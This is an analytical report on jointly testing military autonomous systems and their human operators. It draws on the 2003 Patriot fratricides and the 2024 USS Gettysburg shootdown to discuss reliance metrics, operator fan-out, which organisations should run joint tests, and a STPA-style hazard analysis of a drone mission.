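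American and British officials explained the accident differently. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the jet's IFF and found that the crew had followed their procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He cited the IFF failure, Patriot's wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and its weak rules for opening fire. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists the crew's training, the firing doctrine, and the fact that the battery was operating on its own.

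Testing the Patriot and the Tornado separately could have found some of these problems. Flying ordinary jets past a Patriot radar might have shown that its classification criteria were too wide. Querying the Tornado's IFF from outside the aircraft could have revealed the fault. But neither test would have presented a jet with failed IFF to a crew who were cut off from headquarters and trained to trust the system's classification.

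The second shootdown grew out of a precaution against another accident like the first. Hawley gives this sequence:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.
2. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a shot.
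4. The batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know that this would happen or forgot it under pressure.
5. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected meeting point. There was no ballistic missile there, but there was a US Navy F/A-18, which it destroyed.

The launcher worked as designed, and the director's order made sense given what he thought it would do. To expose the problem, testers would have needed to show a false track to a headquarters and a battery working together. They could also have asked the director, before he gave the order, what would happen if the launchers went to ready at that point.

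Brookings cites a 2019 CNA report that conflicts with Hawley's account of this shootdown. In the CNA report, the operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire without examining the evidence independently. If that is what happened, testers should check whether crews question recommendations, but if the launcher fired automatically, they should check whether everyone knows what mode the system is in. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he worked on the Army's review of the accidents, but it seems sensible to test for both.

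Patriot crews also had far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles to deal with. Brookings quotes figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. In the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. By Hawley's count, Patriot made only 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18%) were mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the rate was about one in 20,000, though many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot. A crew deciding whether to trust an alarm needs the 18% figure, which a test would not produce if half of its targets were enemy missiles.

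According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that forces could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors. The Air Force had already responded to the second shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this was often impractical against ballistic missiles because they arrive too quickly. Patriot units fired nothing more in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Within weeks, the military had gone from relying too much on the system to hardly using it.

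### The cruiser that fired on its own jets

When USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, the captain made the decision to fire, but he and his crew relied on a picture of the situation that machines had put together. The crew did not know that some of those machines had failed.

The sailors on watch did not know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data link between the ships and jets, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. Observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship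 missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing.

The cruiser launched two missiles within about a minute. One destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

Investigators concluded that people across the carrier's strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), these people failed to provide "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

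Lack of practice together probably made that harder. The Gettysburg commanded the group's air defence, but The War Zone reports that it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strike. An official told investigators that he would have liked a joint sail of more than two days. He said the group had worked through a list of events without the chance to find out what did not work and try another way.

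The crew's share of the blame is harder to determine, because a better crew might have held fire but would have had the same faulty equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes the finding that the captain's decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". But the investigators also listed the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem was not confined to cruisers, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting its ships' combat systems.

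A joint exercise with simulated weapons can measure how long the crew would go on trusting the IFF after it failed. Checking the IFF alone would not have shown this. Testers would cut the IFF feed partway through a watch, without warning, and record how long someone takes to notice and whether anyone on another ship or aircraft speaks up.

### How operators shape a machine's record

Operators decide when to switch a machine on and when to take over from it, so they also decide which situations it operates in. This can make the machine's record misleading. Test pilots, for example, have switched off a dogfighting AI.

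Suppose a drone is assigned 100 missions, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. On its own, it would complete 95% of the easy missions and half of the hard ones, for a total of 86. But its operator takes over before every hard mission, so the log of its autonomous missions contains only the 80 easy ones and shows a 95% success rate. A commander who reads that figure might reduce supervision, and the drone would then have to fly the hard missions on its own too.

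The bias can also make the drone look worse than it is if the operator uses it only when a mission is already going badly. Testers should therefore log every takeover and the reason for it. They can then recreate the situation in a simulator and see what the machine would have done.

Trust and use can also reinforce each other. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a person and an AI planning a strike together. In the model, trust and shared awareness raise the AI's authority, while uncertainty lowers it. Trust and authority grew for the first 30 minutes, but then trust collapsed and the AI abruptly lost its authority. The planned strike met the legal test of proportionality for only 44% of the mission window.

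The model uses no data from real operators. Its workload equation also seems to be reversed, since workload falls fastest when the AI has the least authority. The model is best read as an illustration of how suddenly operators could withdraw their trust. Testers can check whether real operators do this by recording how much authority they give a machine throughout a mission, including after it makes a mistake.

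### Testing the pair

ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, recommends testing the person and the machine as one system. A simple way is to run the same scenarios with the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. If the pair does worse than the machine alone, there is a problem with how they work together, even if each performs well alone.

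The focus of a test depends on the form of control. The Department of Defense recommends in its guidebook that tests of in-the-loop systems concentrate on whether the display helps people make informed decisions. For on-the-loop systems, testers should check whether the machine detects problems and alerts its operator, and whether the operator responds well. For systems that act without a person available to intervene, testers should check whether they work reliably within the limits a person has set.

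The guidebook also recommends measuring situation awareness at three levels: what people perceive, what they understand and what they expect to happen next. In an exercise, testers can pause the action, blank the screens and ask where the nearest friendly aircraft is, what mode the system is in and what it will do if nobody touches it for 30 seconds. They can then compare the answers with the recorded facts. The pauses interrupt the exercise, so it makes sense to use them in a simulator first.

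Workload is harder to measure. Operators can rate their own, though they may misremember the worst minute. Testers can also give them a small extra task, such as acknowledging a light, and note when they stop doing it. An operator who completes every mission but drops the extra task halfway through has little capacity left for an emergency. The Department of Defense warns that reaction times and accuracy alone may miss important parts of human performance when many systems work together.

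The results will depend on who takes part. A rested test team that knows the software well may do much better than a tired crew in its third week, and tests may need to be repeated when a new crew rotates in. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring performance under different levels of stress, workload and fatigue. It also notes that its methods assume people respond fairly predictably, which may not be true under pressure.

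Hawley found that mistakes like those of 2003 kept happening in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for. If every event in a test comes from the training syllabus, the test will mostly measure how well the crew remember their drills.

### Comparing reliance with reliability

A common way to measure reliance is to count how often operators accept a machine's recommendations. On its own, this figure can be badly misleading. In the invented example below, a machine classifies 100 vehicles as friendly or hostile and gets 90 right. Two crews each accept 90 of its classifications and reverse the other ten.

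| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications accepted | 81 | 88 |
| Wrong classifications accepted | 9 | 2 |
| Correct classifications reversed | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong classifications reversed | 1 | 8 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **82** | **96** |

A crew that accepts a machine's output as often as the machine is right may still be accepting the wrong output. For example, two crews might each accept 90% of the classifications from a machine that is right 90% of the time. Crew A cannot tell correct classifications from wrong ones and does worse than the machine would alone, while crew B catches most of the errors and does better than the machine. Testers therefore need to record separately how often operators accept wrong output and how often they reject correct output.

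Testers also need to assess reliance on the machine separately for each set of conditions. If the machine is right 98% of the time in open country and 70% in towns, operators should check it much more often in towns. A crew that checks equally often in both is either relying on it too much in towns or wasting time in open country.

Testing whether crews notice a machine's errors is harder when the machine is reliable, because its errors are too rare to study. Testers can insert errors, but a crew that sees one every ten minutes will soon become suspicious and check more than it would in service. Testers can instead insert a single error late in a long, quiet shift and repeat the test with many crews. Even then, the estimate will be rough. If 5 of 20 crews miss the error, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%.

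After the error, testers should time how long the crew take to notice it, work out what went wrong and regain control. They can then compare those times with the time available before harm is done. On the Gettysburg, nearly five minutes passed between the first radio call and an order to stop, far longer than a missile takes to reach a nearby jet.

Testers can also learn from what the crew do after an error. If they reject the machine's next 20 correct recommendations, that error has done much more harm than a single bad decision would. Larwood and colleagues suggest continuing to monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which could reveal this behaviour in service as well as in tests.

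Handing control from the machine to a person deserves its own test. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a safety analysis by a team of experts before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the required safety reviews were already complete, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some procedures for handing over control between person and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe may have been unsafe.

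### How many systems can one person supervise?

An operator may have to supervise several systems at once. The usual rough estimate of how many is called fan-out:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a system can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before it can be left alone again. Fan-out is the number of systems one operator can manage. If each drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 12 + 1 = 6, because the operator has time to deal with five other drones while the first works alone.

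This assumes that the drones do not affect each other. Suppose whenever the operator changes one drone's route, she must check that it does not cross another's. If this raises the interaction time from 12 seconds to 20, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. Tests with one drone at a time would have missed the extra checking and given a fan-out of 6. With six drones, each would now wait 100 seconds between visits, 40 seconds longer than it can safely be left.

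Even the correct figure is an upper limit, because an operator with six drones and 12-second interactions is busy every second, with no time to talk to anyone, think ahead or deal with a surprise. The formula also assumes that the drones need attention one after another. If each needed attention at random for a sixth of the time, two or more of the six would need it at once about 26% of the time. Jamming could make all six need help at once, and the last would then wait a minute for the operator.

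More capable drones may not raise the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, as much as a buyer hopes. If better software doubles the neglect time to 120 seconds, the fan-out should rise from 6 to 11. But an operator who has not looked at a drone for two minutes will need longer to catch up. If that doubles the interaction time to 24 seconds, the fan-out stays at 6. Testers should therefore measure both times again after every major upgrade, with the full group of drones and under conditions that make several of them need help at once.

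## Deciding who is responsible for the test

Armed forces usually buy equipment through programme offices, each responsible for the cost, schedule and performance of one system. If a drone and an air-defence battery each meet their own requirements, both offices have done their jobs, even if the battery would shoot the drone down. There is the same gap in responsibility in CNA's case of the destroyer, radar aircraft and fighter that each display the same jet differently. The radar aircraft belongs to the Air Force and the other two to the Navy, and all three could pass their own programmes' tests.

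Funding makes it harder to settle who is responsible for a joint test. Suppose five programmes share a battlespace, and a £4 million joint test would prevent £10 million of losses, spread evenly among them. Each programme would gain only £2 million, so none will pay for the test alone. If they split the bill, each would pay £800,000 and still benefit, but each would benefit more if the other four paid. Unless somebody can make them all contribute, the test may never happen.

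Wallin's report for CNAS recommends that each service appoint a leader, or empower an existing one, to keep its autonomous systems compatible. Programmes whose systems appear in the same operational concept would work together from early on. Testing authorities would coordinate their policies and then certify that the systems are compatible enough. This would be an improvement, but if an Army leader and a Navy leader disagree about whose drone should change, they would still need someone above them to decide.

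### Why one authority might help

A single test authority could check how systems from different programmes affect one another. Twelve programmes make 66 possible pairs, and no programme office has much reason to list them, let alone work out which are dangerous. The authority could also require programmes to supply their systems for trials. A manager who is behind schedule has little to gain from lending a prototype to somebody else's trial, where it might break or look bad.

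It could also impose common criteria. Suppose two drones pass each other three times in a trial, at 40, 90 and 120 metres. If one maker counts anything under 50 metres as a near miss and the other counts anything under 150, the first will report one near miss and the second will report three. Some things, though, do not yet have a good measure. The Department of Defense admits in its guidebook that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

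If programmes shared ranges and data, they would avoid paying for the same thing twice, and testers could see a fault that shows up faintly in several programmes' results. The Pentagon is some way from such sharing. Its test oversight office relies on a data repository that a contractor manages, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

Finally, an authority outside the programmes would be independent of the people who want to field the system. A manager who has promised delivery by June is in a poor position to judge a test that might delay it until December.

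The Defense Science Board (2024) partly agrees with this diagnosis. It recommended that the Pentagon move beyond testing organised around acquisition and let testing continue into training and operations. That is a reason not to leave all testing to programmes, but it doesn't follow that one organisation should do it instead.

### How the United States divides the job

The United States already has a central certifier for part of the problem, the Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC). JITC describes itself as the department's joint interoperability certifier and its only operational test agency for information technology outside the services. It also identified the 43 interoperability problems in the exercises of 1996 and 1997.

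The Department of Defense's *Interoperability of Information Technology, Including National Security Systems* (Instruction 8330.01, 2022) sets out how interoperability certification works. A programme office describes what information its system must exchange and plans tests of those exchanges. The office's service or agency must fund the tests. The Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC) reviews the plans, and it can use evidence from developmental tests, operational tests or joint exercises. It then certifies the system, certifies it with conditions or refuses. The programme must renew the certificate every four years, or sooner if a change might affect interoperability.

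JITC's leverage comes from the network, because a system normally needs a certificate before it can connect to an operational one. This is a useful power, but it has several gaps:

- The criteria centre on exchanging information and on whether the exchange serves the operation. The two munitions that disagreed about a vehicle could probably pass.
- Systems that a force buys for an urgent operational need can usually connect without a certificate. Wartime drone purchases could easily fit that description.
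- Programmes can obtain waivers and interim certificates. The department even keeps an "operating at risk list" of systems that are on a network with no certificate or waiver at all.
- The owner of a system decides whether a change calls for a new certificate, in coordination with JITC and the Joint Chiefs. The owner may be the last to notice that an update has upset somebody else's system.

Refusing a network connection also has less effect on a machine that can fight without one. Disputes that JITC and a service cannot settle go to a steering group with three co-chairs, which may be slow to decide whose software has to change.

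Still, a planner who wants to use a joint exercise as a test has more support in Pentagon policy than many may realise. Instruction 8330.01 directs the department's operational testers to write guidelines for evaluating interoperability during joint exercises.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is meant to provide independent oversight of testing. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, Congress created the office in 1983 to advise the defence secretary, and the president nominates its head, subject to Senate confirmation. The office mostly oversees tests that others run. It can say publicly that a test was inadequate, but other people decide whether to field the system.

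In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 staff and was to keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

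The office has since recovered some of its posts. According to GAO, it had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, though GAO says that several factors contributed. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

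DOT&E oversees programmes one by one from a list, which can leave gaps in joint testing. If a missile battery is on the list and the drone flying past it is not, the office will see only the battery's side of the interaction. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of non-major programmes, such as those that use the faster "middle tier" route.

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 adds another check by requiring senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These officials can stop a weapon, which DOT&E cannot. But each review covers a particular weapon, and an unarmed scout drone that sends it bad targets would not normally need its own review. The Department of War describes its guidebook on testing autonomous systems as a way to explain policy and share good practice, so the guidebook doesn't make anyone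 responsible for this gap either.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

The Autonomous Warfare Command is the obvious candidate to take charge of the test, but it does not exist yet. Hegseth announced in September 2026 that it would speed up the adoption of autonomous systems in all the services. He wanted to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and move decisions and money closer to frontline units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

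*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's proposed acquisition and "service-like" powers with Congress by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command start work by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. The approved mission covers building and sustaining uncrewed systems and adapting them in use, but does not mention testing.

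With a budget and authority across the services, the command could order an Army drone and a Navy drone onto the same range and pay for the day's testing, which no programme office can do. But it would also be buying those drones and fighting with them, so it would be evaluating its own work. If it is made responsible for testing, someone else should decide whether its tests were adequate, and DOT&E is less able to do that now than it was two years ago.

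The services will also keep some of the responsibility. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the new command. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that the Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Adding more of these bodies could make it harder to tell who is responsible for a joint test until someone writes down which of them can order one.

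Meanwhile, parts of the services organise large tests themselves. According to Seapower Magazine's *EXERCISE Gray Flag* (2026), the US Navy's aviation testers hold Gray Flag in California every year to find integration problems before crews meet them on deployment, and military aircraft flew more than 750 sorties at the 2026 event. The number of sorties doesn't measure how many problems the testers found, but the event shows that a service's testers can bring a large force together without waiting for a new command.

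### The British reform

Britain is trying to centralise the services testers use more than the decisions they make. The Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, describes a reform called Future Advantage Through Evaluation, or FATE.

The ministry already manages some test support centrally, such as its contract with the company QinetiQ for ranges. It now wants common rules so that testers across defence can find and use each other's data, which is held in separate stores. It also wants mobile equipment that can collect test data during exercises, and better links to its ranges, many of which are geographically and digitally cut off from the rest of defence. The Front Line Commands, which run the Navy, Army, Air Force and joint forces, lead much of the work on new test technology.

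The ministry plans to rely more on simulation, partly because it expects routine live testing of systems of systems to become "prohibitively expensive". A shared range contract would help two commands that had already agreed to a joint test, but FATE does not say who could order them to hold one or who could stop a system that performed badly. The ministry still has to consult on how the whole enterprise should operate, and those powers are worth settling before it decides on more data standards.

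The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) quotes Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, who told the inquiry that good people were working on defence AI in a "slightly fragmented system". He was talking about AI in general, but joint testing depends on the links between organisations that he thought were weak, which suggests that coordination needs attention.

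### When no one can give the order

A coalition can't have a single test authority in the full sense, because no nation can order another's drones onto a range or demand their software, so its members have to agree. According to *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), the United States then had bilateral test agreements with 11 countries and a multinational one with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It had also begun negotiating another with Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

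Under these agreements, countries can test together, use each other's test facilities for a fee, and post staff there. Stanley-Lockman thinks paying per test would be quicker to arrange than building joint test sites, which require governments to agree on budgets and coordinate their politics. Testing abroad can also give allies better reason to trust a system by showing that it behaves predictably on an unfamiliar range.

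Paying for time on a range does not entitle a nation to see a partner's logs. If an Australian boat turns across the path of an American one, the Americans may learn where it went without learning why. Nations therefore need to agree on data sharing before the exercise, including who will investigate an accident and what each side must hand over. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), produced by a group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts, proposes that governments consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, including those in exercises.

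Allies do already bring autonomous systems together:

- In October 2026 the United States, Britain and Australia tested autonomous and crewed maritime systems off California, according to Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*.
- Australia, Japan and the United States ran an experiment with autonomous maritime systems at the exercise Keen Sword 27, as Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026) reports. Japan was not a party to any of the test agreements that Stanley-Lockman listed in 2021.
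- NATO plans to combine two programmes in 2027 to demonstrate a command-and-control system for underwater operations, according to Cazalet (2026), in *AUWB-MN*.

These events depend on volunteers, who tend to bring systems they expect to do well. A host nation can influence them in one way, by setting conditions for using its range. It might let a drone fly only if its owner agrees to share position logs and accept a common way of stopping the trial. If the conditions are too strict, though, the partner can decline to take part, and its system and the host's may then be used together for the first time in an operation.

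### The case against a central authority

Central testing may take too long for a force at war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made this point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He expects AI updates to arrive within hours or days during a war, and he doubts that every one could go back to a central facility. He suggested, as an idea to think through, that units might have their own testers, who would earn a special qualification much as fighter pilots do at Top Gun.

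Queueing theory supports him. If a central facility takes three days on average to run a joint test, it can run ten a month. With five requests a month, the average wait is about three days. With nine, it is about 27 days, even though the facility still has spare capacity. These figures assume that requests arrive at random and that some tests take much longer than others. With 12 requests a month, the backlog grows without limit. A central facility therefore needs to be idle much of the time to respond quickly, and idle facilities are hard to defend when budgets are tight.

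A single process may also be unsuitable for most of what it covers. Speaking at the same event, Wallin worried that the Pentagon would get bogged down if it treated software for personnel records like a weapon.

Central testers can also lose touch with how people use a system. Before the 1991 Gulf War, a central team that tested Patriot according to official procedures would probably not have learned that crews were going to use automatic mode against instructions. A tester living with a battery might have heard the crews talking about it.

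Putting all the expertise in one office is also politically risky, because a single memo can remove most of it. DOT&E lost two thirds of its authorised civilian posts within a month. Several smaller test organisations would be harder to cut all at once.

In *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*, a Hudson Institute paper, Seraphin argues against starting with universal standards. In a federated approach, separate organisations connect their systems for a particular mission without a common authority designing the whole. Engineers and operators would pick a problem, such as finding and striking a mobile missile launcher, and work out how to combine the systems they already have. Software could translate between data formats when necessary. Seraphin warns that if standards are defined from the top down, it could take decades to produce even one working chain from sensor to weapon.

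The focus on missions is a strong idea because testers then know which of the 66 pairs to examine. The paper's advice on testing is less convincing. It proposes evaluating systems individually, partly in simulation, instead of waiting to assemble the complete system of systems. That would be quicker, but individual tests miss failures between systems. The paper itself notes that forces from different services usually combine for the first time when they arrive in the theatre of operations, which seems a good reason to bring them together earlier.

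The history of standards gives some support to both sides. *The Role of Standards in Fostering Capability Evolution* (Schmid, Triezenberg and colleagues, 2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, was prompted by the Pentagon's hope that universal command-and-control interfaces would improve interoperability. It examined two military standards, the messaging standard for the Link 16 data link and a NATO format for radar data on moving ground vehicles.

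Both standards helped different forces work together, and both could be extended. NATO members could propose additions to the radar format through an open process, and analysts who shared the data found new uses for it, such as tracing vehicles back from roadside bombs. Schmid and colleagues concluded that standardising data encouraged innovation, while standardising the links that carry it held innovation back. So a central authority should probably standardise what messages mean without prescribing how they are sent.

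However, even a good standard had to be corrected after it was used in the field. In the 1991 Gulf War, communication suffered because services and platforms had implemented Link 16's messages differently. The standard's managers then removed the ambiguities in it. This is evidence against relying on a central document alone and against leaving each organisation to interpret it independently. Schmid and colleagues chose two successful standards, so their study can't show whether failed standards had the same features.

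### Comparing three arrangements

The table compares three ways of organising joint tests. Real arrangements mix them. American certification, for example, combines a central certifier with tests that the services and agencies pay for.

| | Central authority | Federated | Central rules, local testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can order a joint test?** | The authority | Nobody, so the participants must agree | The centre says when a test is compulsory, and local testers run it |
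| **Who sees all the data?** | The authority | Nobody, unless the participants agree to share | The centre, if everyone has to submit results in a common form |
| **Who can stop fielding?** | The authority, if it has a veto | Each owner, for its own system | Local testers can hold back an update, and the centre can withdraw approval |
| **Who pays?** | A central budget | The participants | Units pay for routine tests, and the centre pays for large ones |

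With a central authority, it is clear who is responsible if two systems fail together and nobody tested them together. Coalitions use a federated arrangement because it respects each member's sovereignty, and it can also move quickly when the participants want the same thing. Central rules with local testing handle frequent changes best, because a unit can check an update on the day it arrives.

Local testing also needs a central body to collect the results, because a single unit may not fly enough to detect a rare fault. Suppose two drones interfere with each other on 1% of flights, and 20 units each fly the pair 15 times. Each unit has only a 14% chance of seeing the fault, and a unit that sees it may dismiss it as a fluke. The fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once across all 300 flights, but if nobody collects the results, every unit could wrongly conclude that the drones don't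 interfere with each other.

Unit testers also work for commanders who want the equipment. A tester who reports to the squadron's commander will find it hard to ground half of the squadron's drones the night before an operation. The centre would have to protect these testers, for instance by letting them report failed tests directly to the centre.

There is little evidence that any arrangement works better than the others. The 43 problems JITC found show that a central body can find failures in joint exercises, but there is no comparison with what the services would have found without it. GAO's review shows that DOT&E lost capacity after the cuts, but it doesn't count the failures that went undetected, which may take years to appear. Voluntary cooperation succeeded with the NATO radar format, but agreeing on a data format is much easier than agreeing to ground an ally's drone. Unit-level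 testing of the sort Shanahan suggested has no record yet that could show whether it works better.

Without better evidence, the most sensible choice within one country seems to be for a central authority to set the rules and for units to test locally, provided the authority has its own money and can compel attendance. The authority should run the first test of any dangerous pairing of systems from different services, because no single unit is likely to have both systems, a test range and enough independence. Units could then repeat a shorter version after each update. The authority should also see contracts before anyone signs them. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that contracts require makers to share information about a system's design and where it uses AI, and a test authority will struggle to get that information later if the government never bought the right to it.

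Armed forces could improve the evidence with little extra work. Whenever two systems fail together in service, investigators could record whether anyone had tested the pair, who had the power to order a test, and how long a test would have taken to schedule. After a few dozen cases, it would be clearer whether most failures happened because nobody was responsible for testing the pair or because the test was still waiting in a queue.

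## Listing the interactions and choosing which to test

Twelve systems on one range can affect each other in far more ways than anyone could test. Planners of a joint test therefore need a list of the interactions that a mission is likely to produce and a way to choose which of them to test.

### Tracing the mission

Testers usually start with the mission and follow it from the first detection to the final effect. The Department of Defense recommends in its guidebook that they break a mission into what the system must do, where, when, with whom and how. It also suggests drawing the steps as a storyboard and checking it with operators, who may know of steps the designers left out.

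Larwood and colleagues use a diagram with a separate lane for each agent (person or machine). Each arrow between lanes represents an interaction. Messages are easy to draw this way, but testers should also draw an arrow wherever one agent's movement or emissions (radio, radar, light or heat) reach another.

Suppose a scout drone from one maker has to find an enemy rocket launcher, and a strike drone from another maker has to destroy it. A human commander approves the strike. Both drones are based behind a friendly air-defence unit, so they fly past it on the way out and back.

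| Stage | What happens | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | Both drones fly past the air-defence unit | The unit's radar detects them, and its crew must recognise them as friendly |
| Detection | The scout reports the launcher | The commander and the strike drone act on the report |
| Approval | The commander orders the strike | The strike drone sets off, but nobody tells the air-defence unit |
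| Approach | The scout sends live video | Its signal may drown out the strike drone's radio |
| Strike | The explosion throws up smoke | The scout cannot see whether the launcher survived |
| Return | The air-defence radar sweeps the strike drone | The drone takes the radar for a threat and dives, so the unit sees an aircraft diving towards it |

A diagram of messages would not show the interaction in the last row, because the drone and the air-defence unit don't send each other any. The radar makes the drone dive, and the dive could lead the crew to shoot it down.

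A grid helps to check that the trace is complete. Four agents have 12 one-way links between them, since each can affect three others. Each link can carry an output, a movement or an emission, so the grid has 36 boxes. With twelve agents, it has 396. Most boxes will have no interaction to record, but someone should have to write "none" in each of those.

Larwood and colleagues then ask questions about each interaction, such as whether a small change in a machine's input causes a large change in its output. If the scout's threshold for reporting a launcher is 50% confidence, and its confidence is close to that, it may report a launcher, withdraw the report and send it again within seconds. The strike drone might turn round each time. Other questions cover whether the machine's errors follow a pattern, whether it conveys its uncertainty, and how it performs at the edge of the conditions it was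 designed for. The analysts trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The map will still be incomplete for some systems. Richard and colleagues point out that AI agents may choose their own tools and information sources while running, and that new subagents can join after certification. Testers should compare the map with the logs of early trials and add any links missing from it.

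### Asking when each order would be unsafe

The mission trace shows where agents affect each other, but not which effects are dangerous. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps identify the dangerous ones. It treats safety as a problem of control, so it can find accidents in which nothing breaks. The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 was partly an accident of this kind, because the launcher worked as designed.

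The Department of Defense describes STPA as having four steps. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. In the example, one loss would be the destruction of a friendly drone, and the hazard would be an air-defence unit that is free to fire while the drone is within range.

They then draw who controls whom, and what feedback each controller relies on. The drawing for this mission contains the following links.

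| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Scout | Search, return | Position, sightings |
| Commander | Strike drone | Attack, abort, return | Position, "mission complete" message |
| Commander | Air-defence unit | Hold fire, lift the hold | Acknowledgement, radar tracks |
| Air-defence crew | Interceptors | Fire | Radar tracks, replies from identification equipment |

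Even this small table shows that the air-defence crew cannot contact either drone. If they are unsure about an aircraft, they have to ask the commander, who may be busy with the strike.

In the third step, analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways, so the eight actions in the table give 32 questions. For the order to hold fire, the answers might be:

- **The commander does not give it.** The drones come back early, and the crew shoot at them.
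- **The commander gives it when it is unsafe to do so.** Enemy drones are following the friendly ones home, and the crew cannot fire at them.
- **The commander gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** He recalls the drones first, and the order to hold fire arrives after one of them is within range.
- **The order stays in force for too short or too long a time.** He lifts it when one drone lands, while the other is still in the air.

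The last step is to work out why a sensible person or machine would do this. Suppose both drones start home from 30 km away, the strike drone at 180 km/h and the scout at 100 km/h. The strike drone lands after 10 minutes and the scout after 18, so lifting the hold in the 8 minutes between could destroy the scout. The commander might lift it then because the two makers use "mission complete" differently. The strike drone sends the message after landing, but the scout sends it when it turns for home. Once the commander has both messages, he may believe both drones have landed.

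This is specific enough to test. Testers would have the drones return at different speeds while sending their normal messages, and see whether the commander lifts the hold early. The crew would use simulated weapons. To pass, the hold must stay in force until both drones have landed, a criterion that also comes from the analysis.

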